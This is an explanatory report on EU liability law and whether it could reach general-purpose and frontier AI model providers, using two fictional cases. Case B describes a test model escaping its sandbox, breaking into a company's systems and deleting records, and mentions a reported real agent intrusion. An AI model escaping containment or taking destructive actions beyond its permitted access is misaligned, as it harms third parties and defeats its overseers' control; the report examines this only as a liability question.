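# Whether EU AI liability rules could reach general-purpose and frontier model providers

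## The legal routes to a model provider and two example cases

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The model provider is the company that develops the model and makes it available, such as OpenAI, Google or Mistral. When a chatbot or software agent built on the model injures someone or costs them money, no single EU statute determines who pays. Claimants have to work with a product liability directive that is about to change, an AI regulation meant to prevent harm, and the civil law of 27 member states. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made AI claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal three years later. Claimants can usually find some ground for suing the company whose name is on the product, but it is much less clear whether they can sue the model provider.

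### From the model to the user

Some people use a general-purpose model through its developer's own app, but many others use it through another company's product, often without knowing whose model it is. A company that builds a product or service on another company's model is called an integrator. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act (recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles) lists several ways to place a model on the market, including direct download and an application programming interface (API). An integrator that downloads a model runs its own copy. If it uses an API instead, the model normally stays on the provider's computers, and the integrator's software sends each user's message there and receives the answer. The provider then keeps far more control over what happens after the sale than it would with a download, which matters for some of the legal tests.

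The integrator usually knows much less about the model than the provider does. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that Article 53 of the AI Act therefore obliges model providers to document technical information about their models, and that integrators need a good understanding of the model to build it in and to meet their own legal duties. The user has a contract with the integrator, and the integrator has one with the model provider, but there is usually no contract between the user and the model provider. A user who wants the provider to pay therefore needs a right that does not depend on a contract.

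The AI Act also separates a *model* from a *system*. A model is an essential component of an AI system, but it becomes a system only when a company adds further components, such as a user interface. In a chatbot, the model is the trained component that produces the text, and the system is that model together with the chat window, the integrator's standing instructions and the filters. According to the European Commission, AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text, typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems too. If a company builds its own model into its own chatbot and sells the chatbot, the Act treats the model as placed on the market as well, and the company has the duties for models in addition to those for systems.

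The Act uses "provider" for both the developer of a model and the developer of a system, so the term is easy to misread. The small firm behind a chatbot is a provider in the second sense, even though it may never have trained a model.

The distinction between models and systems matters because EU lawmakers wrote many AI rules with systems in mind. The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk based on their purpose, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so a rule can clearly cover a product built on the model without directly covering the model's developer.

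### Regulation and civil liability

Regulation sets duties for a company and lets a public authority punish breaches, while civil liability entitles the person harmed to compensation from whoever is legally responsible.

The AI Act regulates model providers but does not compensate injured people. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission had acknowledged in the explanatory text of its *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposal it later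 withdrew, that safety requirements "do not provide individual relief to those that have suffered damage". The AI Act gives individuals only a right to an explanation and a right to complain to the supervising authorities, according to Cristina Frattone in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

Still, safety law and liability law affect each other. The Commission called safety and liability "two sides of the same coin", meaning that safety rules apply before an accident and liability rules after it, and that the prospect of paying compensation gives companies a reason to follow the safety rules. A court may also consider a regulatory duty when it decides how a careful company should have behaved. This does not mean that every breach of the AI Act entitles someone to compensation.

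Civil liability is either fault-based or strict. In a fault-based claim, the claimant normally has to prove that the defendant acted negligently or intentionally, that damage occurred, and that the defendant's conduct caused it. Negligence means falling short of a duty of care, the standard of conduct the law requires to avoid harming others. Fault-based claims are harder to prove when AI is involved, because the claimant may have to show that something the defendant did, such as a choice about training data made two years earlier, led to one particular output, when even the developer cannot fully explain how the model produced it.

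Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault. If a glass bottle explodes in a customer's hand, the customer does not have to show what went wrong at the bottling plant or whether anyone there was careless. Under EU product liability law, the claimant still has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between the two, although courts can presume some of this in some cases.

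Suppose that a provider tests a model as thoroughly as any careful developer would, and the model nonetheless gives a user dangerous advice. A claim based on negligent testing fails, because the testing was not negligent. A strict liability claim could succeed if the product offered less safety than the public is entitled to expect. (The gap is narrower than it looks. A manufacturer can generally escape strict liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, so the question of what a developer could have known comes back as a defence.)

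### Four bodies of law

National tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, is the oldest and broadest of the possible routes. Each member state has its own tort law and decides which losses count, what fault means and how convincing the proof must be. By default, the law of the country where the damage occurs governs the claim, so the same model failure could lead to different results in Lisbon and Warsaw. As the European Commission noted in 2022, all member states' tort laws include duties of care based on some version of how a reasonable person would act, and those duties also apply to the use of AI. Both companies and individuals can bring fault claims.

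Strict liability for products, by contrast, is largely uniform across the EU. Since 1985 it has rested on a directive, a type of EU law that requires member states to achieve a set result by changing their own laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 text. It expressly covers software, whether on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. It is narrower than tort law in other ways, because only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy are not enough for a claim.

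The revised directive covers products that reach the market, or that a business first puts into service, after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summary. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products, so courts will apply both for years. Neither directive displaces tort law, so a claimant can allege a defect under the applicable directive and negligence under national law in the same dispute.

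The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They include the documentation duties of Article 53 and, for models with "systemic risk", the extra safety duties of Article 55. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Systemic-risk models are the nearest legal equivalent to what the industry calls frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. As a regulation, the Act binds companies directly, without national legislation. It contains no right to compensation, but it may help a claimant show what the provider should have done, and the documents it requires may serve as evidence.

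The 2022 proposal, which never became law, would have helped claimants prove their case but would not have created a new ground for suing. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence and applied rebuttable presumptions, which treat a fact as proved unless the defendant disproves it. National law would still have governed fault.

The Commission published its proposal for an AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, together with its plan to revise product liability. The product liability rules were adopted, while work on the AI liability proposal waited for the AI Act. In September 2024, a study for the European Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose models. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal and approved the withdrawal on 16 July, and the official notice appeared on 6 October, according to the Council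 of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). The Commission said that no agreement was in sight and left open whether it would try a revised proposal or another approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*. Parliament's internal market committee also called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file history.

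Claimants are left with product liability for the harms it covers and, for the rest, national tort law with whatever help with proof each country offers. Frattone, writing for Verfassungsblog before the proposal was formally withdrawn, thought that the withdrawal would hurt victims more than businesses. The proposal dealt with evidence and procedure, so companies would still have needed advice on 27 national laws, while claimants would have gained help with proof that they badly lacked. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by October 2026 EU lawmakers were divided over bringing AI liability rules back.

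### Two invented cases

The people, companies and sums in the following cases are fictional.

**Case A: the wellbeing chatbot.** A company with nine employees sells a wellbeing chatbot to consumers by subscription. The chatbot runs on a frontier model, which the company accesses through the provider's API. The company has not retrained the model, but has written standing instructions that tell it to be warm and encouraging. The company displays a notice that the chatbot is an AI and not a doctor. It does not market the chatbot as a medical product, and the chatbot is not a high-risk system under the AI Act.

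A user who takes medicine for high blood pressure tells the chatbot about feeling sluggish. Over several evenings it recommends a five-day fast without asking about medication. The user follows the advice, faints on the stairs and breaks a hip. Treatment and lost earnings come to €60,000. The small company has hardly any money and no suitable insurance, and the model provider's standard terms limit what the company could recover from the provider. So the user seeks compensation from the model provider, which the user has never dealt with.

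The user's claim has some strength because it involves a physical injury, the kind of harm that product liability law exists to compensate. But it is hard to tell where the bad advice came from. The model's training may have been at fault, or the instruction to be encouraging may have made an otherwise cautious model agree too readily. The user's own decision also came between the advice and the fall. The 2022 proposal would have excluded damage caused by a human assessment where the AI had only supplied advice, on the reasoning that causation is then no harder to prove than in a case without AI. Frattone objected that people often rely on such advice without really examining it.

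**Case B: the escaped test.** A model provider is internally testing an unreleased frontier model that has passed the threshold of 10^25 training operations. During an exercise in finding security weaknesses, the model escapes the closed test environment, reaches the internet and enters the computer systems of a wholesaler in another EU country, where it deletes order records. The warehouse stops operating for four days, and lost sales and repairs cost the wholesaler €3 million. Nobody is physically injured. The facts resemble an incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

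Case B may well be the harder claim in law, although it looks easier on the facts. The model provider built the model, ran the test and controlled the environment, and there is no integrator to share the blame or user whose choice complicates the claim. But the victim is a company with business losses, which puts it outside the revised Product Liability Directive. The provider also had not yet placed the model on the market, which is what triggers many EU product duties. The EU AI Act is unclear on this point too. Its recital excludes models in pure research and development from the definition of a general-purpose model, but also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

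### The questions a claim must answer

A lawyer for either claimant would have to work through the same questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does any law give this claimant a right to compensation for this kind of loss, and does that law extend to the developer of a model as well as to the seller of a system?
2. If the claim depends on fault, which duty of care did the model provider breach? Can a breach of the AI Act serve as that fault, and was the rule in question meant to protect people like the claimant against this kind of harm?
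3. If the claim depends on a defect, is the model a product or a component, is its provider the manufacturer, and was the model less safe than the law requires? Had the provider placed it on the market at all?
4. Can the claimant prove that the fault or defect caused the harm, when an integrator's instructions, a user's decision or the model's own unpredictable behaviour lies in between?
5. If several companies are responsible, which of them bears the cost in the end, and how far can their contracts move it from one to another?
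6. If the same model has harmed thousands of people, each for a sum too small to justify a lawsuit, can they bring one action together?

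## Whether the 2022 proposal covered general-purpose models

The articles and recitals of the 2022 proposal do not mention general-purpose models, so anyone suing a model provider would have had to rely on the proposal's general wording. Under that wording, a model provider could probably have been a defendant. However, the provisions that would have helped claimants most with evidence were for claims about high-risk systems, and few model providers would have counted as the provider of such a system.

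Timing partly explains this. The Commission took its definitions from its own 2021 draft of the AI Act, which dealt with systems. *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act* (Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell, 2025) traces how lawmakers added separate definitions for general-purpose AI in later drafts. But timing cannot explain why the second version of the liability proposal still left out general-purpose models. The Commission's staff sent that version to national delegations in July 2024, when the AI Act was complete (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). They had updated the article numbers and replaced "user" with "deployer", the final Act's term for whoever uses an AI system professionally.

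### Whether a model counts as an "AI system"

Article 1 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) covered non-contractual, fault-based claims for damage caused by an "AI system", a term that had the same meaning as in the AI Act. The final Act treats a model as only a component of a system, so a model on its own, such as a file of trained parameters on a download site, falls outside the definition.

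The distinction between a model and a system has limited practical importance, because a model rarely harms anyone without software around it. By the time a person reads an answer or an agent deletes a file, someone has added that software and created a system. The remaining question is whether the claimant could sue a company that supplied only the model.

The proposal's wording favours the claimant. Under Article 2, a claim had to concern damage from an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The defendant was the person whom the claimant sued, and the definition did not require that person to have built the system. In recital 15 the Commission named the system's provider and user only as examples of people who might be at fault, and its explanatory text described claims based on "the fault of any person". The user in Case A could therefore have argued that the chatbot is an AI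 system, that its output led to the injury, and that the model provider's carelessness caused that output. A model provider would have answered that the Commission had only the makers and users of systems in mind, which may be true but is hard to find in the text.

Article 2 would also have allowed claims by companies as well as individuals, and by insurers that had already paid the victim and taken over the claim. The wholesaler in Case B, which cannot use the revised Product Liability Directive, would have qualified as a claimant. National law would still have decided whether lost sales count as damage.

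### Getting evidence from the provider

In both cases the model provider holds most of the evidence of its own fault, such as test results, internal risk reports and logs. Article 3 would have allowed a court to order a company to disclose such evidence, even before the claimant had filed a lawsuit. Before suing, the claimant would have had to ask the company for the evidence and be refused, and then give the court enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court could have ordered only what was necessary and proportionate, and would have had to protect trade secrets.

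If a defendant in a damages claim ignored the order, the court would presume, in the claimant's favour, that the defendant had breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could still rebut that presumption.

However, Article 3 applied only to evidence about "a specific high-risk AI system". Neither the wellbeing chatbot nor the experimental agent in Case B is a high-risk system, so neither claimant could have obtained a disclosure order under Article 3. They also could not have relied on the presumption of breach, which depended on such an order.

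In recital 18, the Commission defended this limit by arguing that the AI Act requires only developers of high-risk systems to keep such detailed records, and that expecting the same of others would be disproportionate. This argument no longer fits model providers well, because Article 53 of the final Act requires most of them to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested their models, and Article 55 adds evaluation and incident records for systemic-risk models. A court order would often have covered documents that the provider already had to keep.

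*The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2022) called the restriction to high-risk systems the biggest problem with the disclosure procedure. The Commission's product liability proposal, published the same day, had a disclosure rule without that restriction, so developers of other systems could not count on avoiding disclosure. Hacker wanted disclosure to be available once a claimant had shown damage and the involvement of an AI system, with a stricter test for competitors who might be seeking trade secrets. Hacker also doubted that the documents would help much by themselves, because the documentation required by the AI Act is written for engineers and regulators, and a claimant's lawyer would need to pay an expert to interpret it.

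The July 2024 revision may have extended evidence orders to developers of general-purpose models. Article 3 allowed these orders against a "provider", which in 2022 meant the developer of a system. The revised text used the definition in the final AI Act, which also covers those developers. On a literal reading, a job applicant suing the maker of a high-risk recruitment tool could have asked the court for evidence from the company whose model the tool used, after first trying to get it from the toolmaker. The Commission's staff may not have intended this, but it would have fitted recital 19, which allowed for orders against third parties that the AI Act obliges to keep relevant records. It would not have helped the claimants in Case A and Case B, because neither case involves a high-risk system.

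### The presumption in Article 4

A fault-based claim against an AI company has two causal links. The company's fault has to have influenced what the system did, and what the system did has to have caused the damage. Article 4 dealt only with the first link. A court would have presumed it if three conditions were met:

1. The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order. The fault had to be a breach of a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred".
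2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the system's output or its failure to produce one.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of it, gave rise to the damage.

Hacker illustrated the mechanism with a hypothetical bank robbery. The bank runs face recognition software on its camera footage, and the software wrongly identifies a female client as the robber. The bank automatically freezes her accounts, she misses her payments, and she loses her home. Only 25% of the developer's training images showed women, but she would struggle to prove that this imbalance caused the error, since software with balanced training data also makes mistakes. If she showed that the training data broke the AI Act's quality rules, the court would presume under Article 4 that the imbalance caused the error, and the developer would have to disprove it. She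 would probably need an expert to show that the rules were broken.

For the provider of a high-risk system, only five breaches counted as fault: training on data that did not meet the Act's quality criteria; not making the system transparent enough; not designing it for effective human oversight; not reaching an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; and not immediately correcting or withdrawing a non-compliant system. The provider could also avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link without it.

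For all other systems, the claimant could have relied on any protective duty in EU or national law, but the presumption would have applied only if the court considered it "excessively difficult" to prove the link between fault and output. In recital 28, the Commission mentioned autonomy and opacity as reasons why proof might be that difficult. The claimant would not have had to explain how the system worked or why that made proof hard.

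The duties of model providers under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act are not among the five breaches, and the July 2024 revision did not add them. In a claim about an ordinary system this would not have ruled them out, because any duty with the right protective purpose would do. (The drafting also left a gap. If someone sued a model provider over another company's high-risk system, neither the list of five breaches nor the test of excessive difficulty would have applied, so the supplier of the component would have been easier to reach than the maker of the product. Nobody seems to have planned that.)

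### Applying Article 4 to the two cases

Suppose that in Case A the provider's own tests had shown that the model tends to endorse risky diets when an integrator tells it to be encouraging, and that the provider released it without a fix or a warning. The user could call this a breach of the national duty of care. But the provider holds the test results, and Article 3 does not give the user access to them. The user would have to learn of them another way, perhaps through national disclosure rules or a published safety report.

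If the user managed that, the presumption could apply, because it is reasonably likely that the flaw influenced the advice, and hardly anyone outside the company could show how its training choices led to one particular recommendation. The user would then have to prove the second link, that the advice led to the fast and the fast to the fall, without a presumption. Hacker expected this link to be the easiest for claimants to prove, because it concerns events in their own lives. That reasoning is convincing for a frozen bank account, but less convincing for a person who chose to fast while taking medicine for high blood pressure, and whom a doctor might have expected to faint at some point anyway.

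Read literally, the exclusion in Recital 15 for human decisions based on AI advice would end the claim in Case A. Two arguments count against applying it there. First, recitals help courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and no article of the proposal contained the exclusion. Second, the Commission's reasoning suits a different situation. If a doctor follows a system's bad recommendation and harms a patient, the patient can sue over the doctor's own decision, and the AI system does not stand between that decision and the injury. In Case A, the victim is the person who acted on the advice, and the conduct in dispute is the model provider's. The system does stand between that conduct and the injury, which is the situation the presumption was meant to address.

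Hacker wanted the exclusion deleted. People who check a machine's output may simply approve it, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the exclusion could have removed much of the proposal's practical use.

In Case B, no human decision came between the output and the damage. The model ran with tools that let it act on computers, so it was probably part of an AI system, and commands that delete records count as output. The proposal borrowed only the AI Act's definition of a system, which does not depend on a sale, so the Act's exclusion of testing before a product reaches the market would not carry over.

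It is less clear what the presumption would add. Hacker noted that it works badly when the carelessness comes after the output. For example, if a bank fails to have a person check a face recognition match, it can easily rebut the presumed link between its fault and the output, because the software would have produced the same match either way. The model provider in Case B could try to argue similarly that a weak barrier around the test did not change how the model tended to behave.

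That defence would probably fail. In recital 25 the Commission gave almost this situation as an example of a fault reasonably likely to have influenced the output: someone breaches a duty to limit the system's area of operation, and damage occurs outside that area. A model that had stayed in the closed environment could not have sent commands to the wholesaler's computers. The provider would do better to argue that the wholesaler could prove such a link easily enough without the presumption, which would then not apply. Either way, the wholesaler would first have to prove, without the provider's logs, that the barrier was carelessly weak.

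The table compares these positions with a claim against an integrator that sells a high-risk product, such as a recruitment tool.

| | High-risk integrator | Model provider in Case A | Model provider in Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 (scope) | Covers the claim | Probably covers the claim, although recital 15 points the other way | Probably covers the claim, if the model and its tools form a system |
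| Article 2 (claimants) | Individuals and companies can claim | The injured user can claim | The wholesaler can claim, although it is a company |
| Article 3 (evidence) | A court can order disclosure, and can presume a breach if the defendant disobeys | No help | No help |
| Article 4 (causation) | Presumes the link from fault to output, once the claimant proves one of five breaches or the court presumes it | Presumes the same link, if the user proves fault and the court finds the link excessively difficult to prove | Presumes the same link on the same terms, but the link may be too easy to prove |
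| Left to the claimant | One of the five breaches, unless the court presumes it, and the link from output to damage | Fault, and the link from output to damage | Fault, and the link from output to damage |

### When a model provider would have been a high-risk provider

A claimant could have used Article 3 directly against a model provider that was also the provider of a high-risk system. Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, which the company offering it largely sets through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A model provider that sells its own tool for ranking job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system. It would also become one if it put its name on another company's high-risk system or substantially modified one. If it only supplies a model to a recruitment software firm, that firm is the provider of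 the system.

A model provider could therefore have stayed out of the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. For example, if a provider forbids customers to use its general assistant for recruitment and an employer ranks applicants with it anyway, the employer has changed the intended purpose and takes over the provider's duties for that system under Article 25 of the AI Act. The original provider would normally have to help the new one with information and technical access, but not if it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Excluding high-risk uses could thus have reduced both the original provider's exposure and the evidence available to others. However, sales material also counts, so a company that forbids recruitment in its terms but advertises its assistant to hiring managers could hardly rely on the prohibition.

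Classification by purpose fits general-purpose models badly, as Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell observed, because they can perform even tasks that nobody anticipated.

EU governments took a much stricter approach in their December 2022 draft of the AI Act. It would have applied the high-risk duties to any general-purpose system that could be used as a high-risk system or as a component of one, unless the provider excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. As Hacker pointed out, the draft would have covered almost all general-purpose systems, and because the liability proposal borrowed the Act's categories, the stricter liability rules would have applied to them too.

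### Hacker's 2022 position

Hacker argued that general-purpose models should face high-risk rules, including high-risk liability, only "in specific high-risk use cases for which they are deployed". The main reason was cost, since a developer that had to prepare for every possible high-risk use would need to assess and monitor thousands of scenarios, most of which would never occur. Hacker thought this would be especially hard on open-source developers and would make things harder for European companies that were already behind.

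The argument is stronger for regulation than for liability, because safety duties apply in advance and to every use, while a court looks at one injury afterwards. The difference is one of degree, since the prospect of liability also makes companies take precautions in advance. Still, a judge in Case A would ask about health advice to ordinary users, which is a predictable use of a chatbot, and would not need the provider to have mapped every use of its model.

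Hacker's alternative scheme would still have helped people like the user in Case A. For systems outside the high-risk category, it included rebuttable presumptions of causation and of fault or defect, which went further than Article 4. Hacker also criticised the use of the high-risk category as a basis for compensation. If an application seriously harms five people in a country of a million, a regulator may reasonably decide that it is not high-risk, but those five people still need a remedy.

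Others thought generality was a reason for stricter treatment. Fernandez (2023), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called for strict liability for general-purpose systems, but only fault-based liability with a reversed burden of proof for other high-risk systems. Hacker's September 2024 study also recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose models themselves, whereas Hacker had earlier favoured covering only their high-risk uses.

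## What the 2024 parliamentary study proposed

Hacker set out this wider position in a study for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, which was handling the 2022 proposal. EU lawmakers had already agreed on the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, and several governments and members of Parliament doubted that a third law was necessary. The committee wanted to know whether the first two had left gaps. Before the study appeared, the law firm Linklaters wrote in *EU AI Liability Directive on hold* that Parliament would probably recommend withdrawing the proposal if the study found none.

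Parliament's research service published Hacker's study on 19 September 2024. According to the law firm Noerr (2024), its main conclusion was that the directive was still necessary because product liability law does not adequately cover harms such as discrimination and purely financial loss. But Hacker wanted a much broader law than the Commission had proposed.

### Criticism of the Commission's assessment

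In *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, Hacker criticised the Commission's 2022 impact assessment for exploring the policy options incompletely and abridging its cost-benefit analysis, especially of strict liability. Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* lists the options that Hacker thought deserved more analysis: a regulation instead of a directive, strict liability with a cap on compensation, a broader set of negligence presumptions, and a full but rebuttable reversal of the burden of proof.

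The Commission expected common rules on AI liability, under the option it chose, to raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7% and add roughly €500 million to €1.1 billion in market value. These figures, which it repeated in its July 2024 revision, support having one set of rules instead of 27, but they do not show whether making claims easier to prove works better than strict liability. The Commission preferred to start with the least intrusive measures and consider stricter ones later. That is a defensible way to treat a young technology, but it disadvantages people injured in the meantime.

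### The "high-impact" category

Under the 2022 proposal, a court could order disclosure only for systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. Hacker wanted to leave that classification alone and add a broader category, "high-impact AI systems", for liability purposes only. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, lists its four main parts:

- high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them
- general-purpose AI
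- autonomous vehicles and other transport systems under older product legislation, such as marine equipment and rail systems, for which the AI Act leaves most requirements to sector-specific law
- insurance uses other than life and health insurance, which the Act already treats as high-risk

According to *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*, a MediaLaws commentary on the study, the reasoning was that the AI Act's classification is based on risks to society as a whole and misses some serious risks to individuals. This develops Hacker's earlier point about the five people whom a regulator may reasonably overlook but a court should not.

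A separate category also partly answers Hacker's own objection from 2022, that developers of general-purpose models could not prepare for thousands of high-risk uses. Being "high-impact" would have mattered only after someone was harmed and looked for evidence, so it would not have required a model provider to prepare for any of those uses.

It is less clear whether the category would have covered models, systems or both. Linklaters gives ChatGPT, a system, as an example, while Noerr read the study as recommending that the directive explicitly include general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The choice would affect anyone harmed by a specialised product. The AI Act defines a general-purpose system as one built on a general-purpose model that can itself serve a variety of purposes. A wellbeing chatbot may be too narrow to qualify, even though the model inside it can write software and translate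 contracts. Including models would avoid this problem, and it fits the rest of the study better, because the safety duties in Article 55 of the AI Act fall on model providers.

### Disclosure orders and the Article 55 presumption

A model provider would first have faced disclosure orders. According to *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the study took up Hacker's 2022 idea of granting these orders once a claimant had shown harm and the involvement of an AI system, and possibly also that it was not implausible that the AI had caused the harm. The defendant would have had to present the evidence in a form that consumers and their lawyers could understand, so claimants would have needed less help from experts to interpret engineering documents.

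As in 2022, competitors would have faced a stricter test. MediaLaws objected that a claimant who is not a competitor today may become one, and called for strict limits on reusing the documents. That concern is realistic for an integrator that sues its supplier and later trains its own model, but it hardly applies to an injured consumer.

The second consequence would have been a new presumption of causation, based on three of the duties that Article 55 imposes on providers of systemic-risk models:

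1. evaluating the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
2. assessing and mitigating systemic risks
3. documenting and reporting serious incidents

If a claimant proved that the provider had breached one of these duties, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the harmful output. The provider could have rebutted this presumption, and the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

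The presumption is more convincing for the first two duties than for the third. A skipped evaluation or an unfixed flaw can easily let a dangerous answer through. Failing to report an incident usually does not affect what a model does next, unless the report would have led to a correction, so a provider could often rebut the presumption for that duty. MediaLaws does not list a breach of Article 55's fourth duty, to protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks, among those that would trigger the presumption.

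Hacker also proposed rules for two likely defences. A provider could rebut the presumption if it had later remedied its breach, for example by carrying out a missing evaluation. But pointing out that all machine learning models make mistakes would not automatically be a defence.

MediaLaws questioned whether the Article 55 presumption would be fair to providers. Nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and therefore every risk, so it would be unclear how much mitigation was enough. Much would depend on the code of practice that the AI Office was then drafting to specify providers' duties. The objection is weaker than it appears, because the presumption applies only after the claimant has proved a breach, and a provider that took adequate steps against foreseeable risks would have a good argument that it had not committed one. The greater danger for providers is a breach unrelated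 to the harm. For example, a company that neglected to test for misuse by hackers might face a claim about medical advice. A court could reject such a claim under the original Article 4, which required it to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.

The proposal also carried a risk for claimants. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, a summary of the study by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, general-purpose systems would have come under paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 4, the rules for high-risk systems. Under paragraph 2, only listed breaches count as fault. In comments that the Council of the European Union circulated in October 2024, Belgium asked whether a claimant who proved some other fault would lose the presumption, and Czechia questioned why the limit applied to high-risk systems but not to less risky ones.

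Someone suing a model provider would no longer have had to convince the court that causation was "excessively difficult" to prove, but they too might have lost the option of relying on ordinary negligence. That loss would have mattered most in claims over smaller general-purpose models, because their providers have no Article 55 duties to breach.

### Case A under the two versions

Suppose again that the provider knew from its own tests that the model tends to endorse risky diets but released it unchanged. Suppose also that the model is one with systemic risk.

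Under the original text, the court could have presumed the link between the release and the advice, but the user would first have had to find out about the tests without relying on Article 3.

Under the study's version, if the provider refused to share the test results, the user could go to court with the hospital record and chat history to show the damage and the involvement of an AI system. The court could then order disclosure, and would presume a breach of duty if the provider disobeyed. This is the largest improvement for the user, who might otherwise never learn that the tests existed.

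The user would then have to show that the test results amount to a breach of Article 55, which would be difficult. The provider evaluated the model and the evaluation worked, so the alleged failure is a failure to mitigate. But the duty to mitigate concerns systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, such as serious effects on public health. One person's fall is not a systemic risk, so the user would have to argue that a tendency to encourage dangerous fasting, repeated across very many conversations, is one. If the court disagreed, the user would be left with the national duty of care and might not have the benefit of a presumption.

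If the court agreed, it would presume that the unfixed flaw led to the advice. The provider could try to rebut this by giving the chatbot's instructions to a corrected version of the model and showing that it still recommends the fast.

The provider might also use the exception in Article 4(4), which denies the presumption to claimants with reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise. France criticised this exception in its comments to the Council because a claimant could obtain an expert report, find it inconclusive and still lose the presumption. Easier disclosure would have made the exception easier to invoke, so the study's first improvement could have undermined its second.

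Neither version would have helped the user prove that the advice led to the injury, and the exclusion in recital 15 could still have been an obstacle. Belgium, citing Hacker's 2022 criticism, wanted the directive to cover harm from advice that a person chooses to follow.

A third version, which Hungary wrote while chairing the Council's negotiations, would have made the causation step simpler than the other two did. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024) removed from Article 4 the distinction between high-risk and other systems, the list of breaches, the test of excessive difficulty and the paragraph 4 exception. The user in Case A could then have relied on ordinary negligence without mentioning Article 55. But the paper did not rewrite Article 3, so the user would still have needed the study's disclosure rule to find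 out about the tests.

### A liability regulation for all software

Hacker's most ambitious recommendation was to replace the AI directive with a software liability regulation. This would change the law's subject from AI to software and its form from a directive to a regulation.

The first change would have extended disclosure and the presumptions to software without AI. The revised Product Liability Directive already covers all software, and Hacker saw no good reason to limit the companion law to AI. Conventional software can also be so complex that a victim cannot prove who was at fault or what caused the failure. Courts would no longer have to decide whether a program counts as AI, which is difficult because the AI Act's definition is broad. If lawmakers preferred to cover only AI, Hacker wanted guidelines with specific examples of what counts as AI and what does not.

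Extending the rules from AI to other software would have made little difference to most claims against model providers, since frontier models are clearly AI. It could have helped when a product combines a model with conventional code. If a booking assistant cancels the wrong flight, the customer may not know whether the model misread the request or the code around it sent the wrong flight number. Under an AI-only law, the rules of evidence could depend on which of these happened.

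The presumption for ordinary software would have applied only where a court found causation excessively difficult to prove, as with AI systems outside the high-risk category. MediaLaws pointed out that courts were to judge this difficulty by features of AI such as autonomy and opacity, which ordinary software may not have. Judges could consider other obstacles instead, such as secret source code or the number of components. But the study's critics were right that someone would have to write that test, and until then developers would not know which products it covered. Developers of ordinary software also have no list of AI Act requirements to follow to show they were careful.

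The second change, from directive to regulation, was meant to keep member states from each writing a different version of the rules. The EU recently made the same switch in product safety law, and Hacker suggested it for product liability too. But the Council adopted the revised Product Liability Directive as a directive on 10 October 2024, three weeks after the study appeared. According to LexBlog, this made a separate regulation on AI liability less likely.

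A regulation would also have left large differences in place unless it defined fault itself, because identical rules of evidence would still have produced different results if national courts disagreed on what the claimant must prove. Belgium explained, for example, that under its law any breach of a legal rule is in principle a fault, even if the rule was not meant to protect the claimant. The 2022 proposal used a narrower view of fault for its presumption. Defining fault at EU level would have solved this problem but intruded much further into national law. Linklaters already considered the move to a regulation one of the study's most controversial ideas because of its intrusion into national law.

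### More kinds of damage

The study listed five kinds of harm that product liability law does not adequately cover: discrimination, violations of personality and other fundamental rights, damage to property used professionally, purely financial loss, and environmental effects such as large models' energy and water use. Hacker saw a particular gap for general-purpose AI because it can produce discriminatory content, hate speech and fake news, which rarely injure anyone physically.

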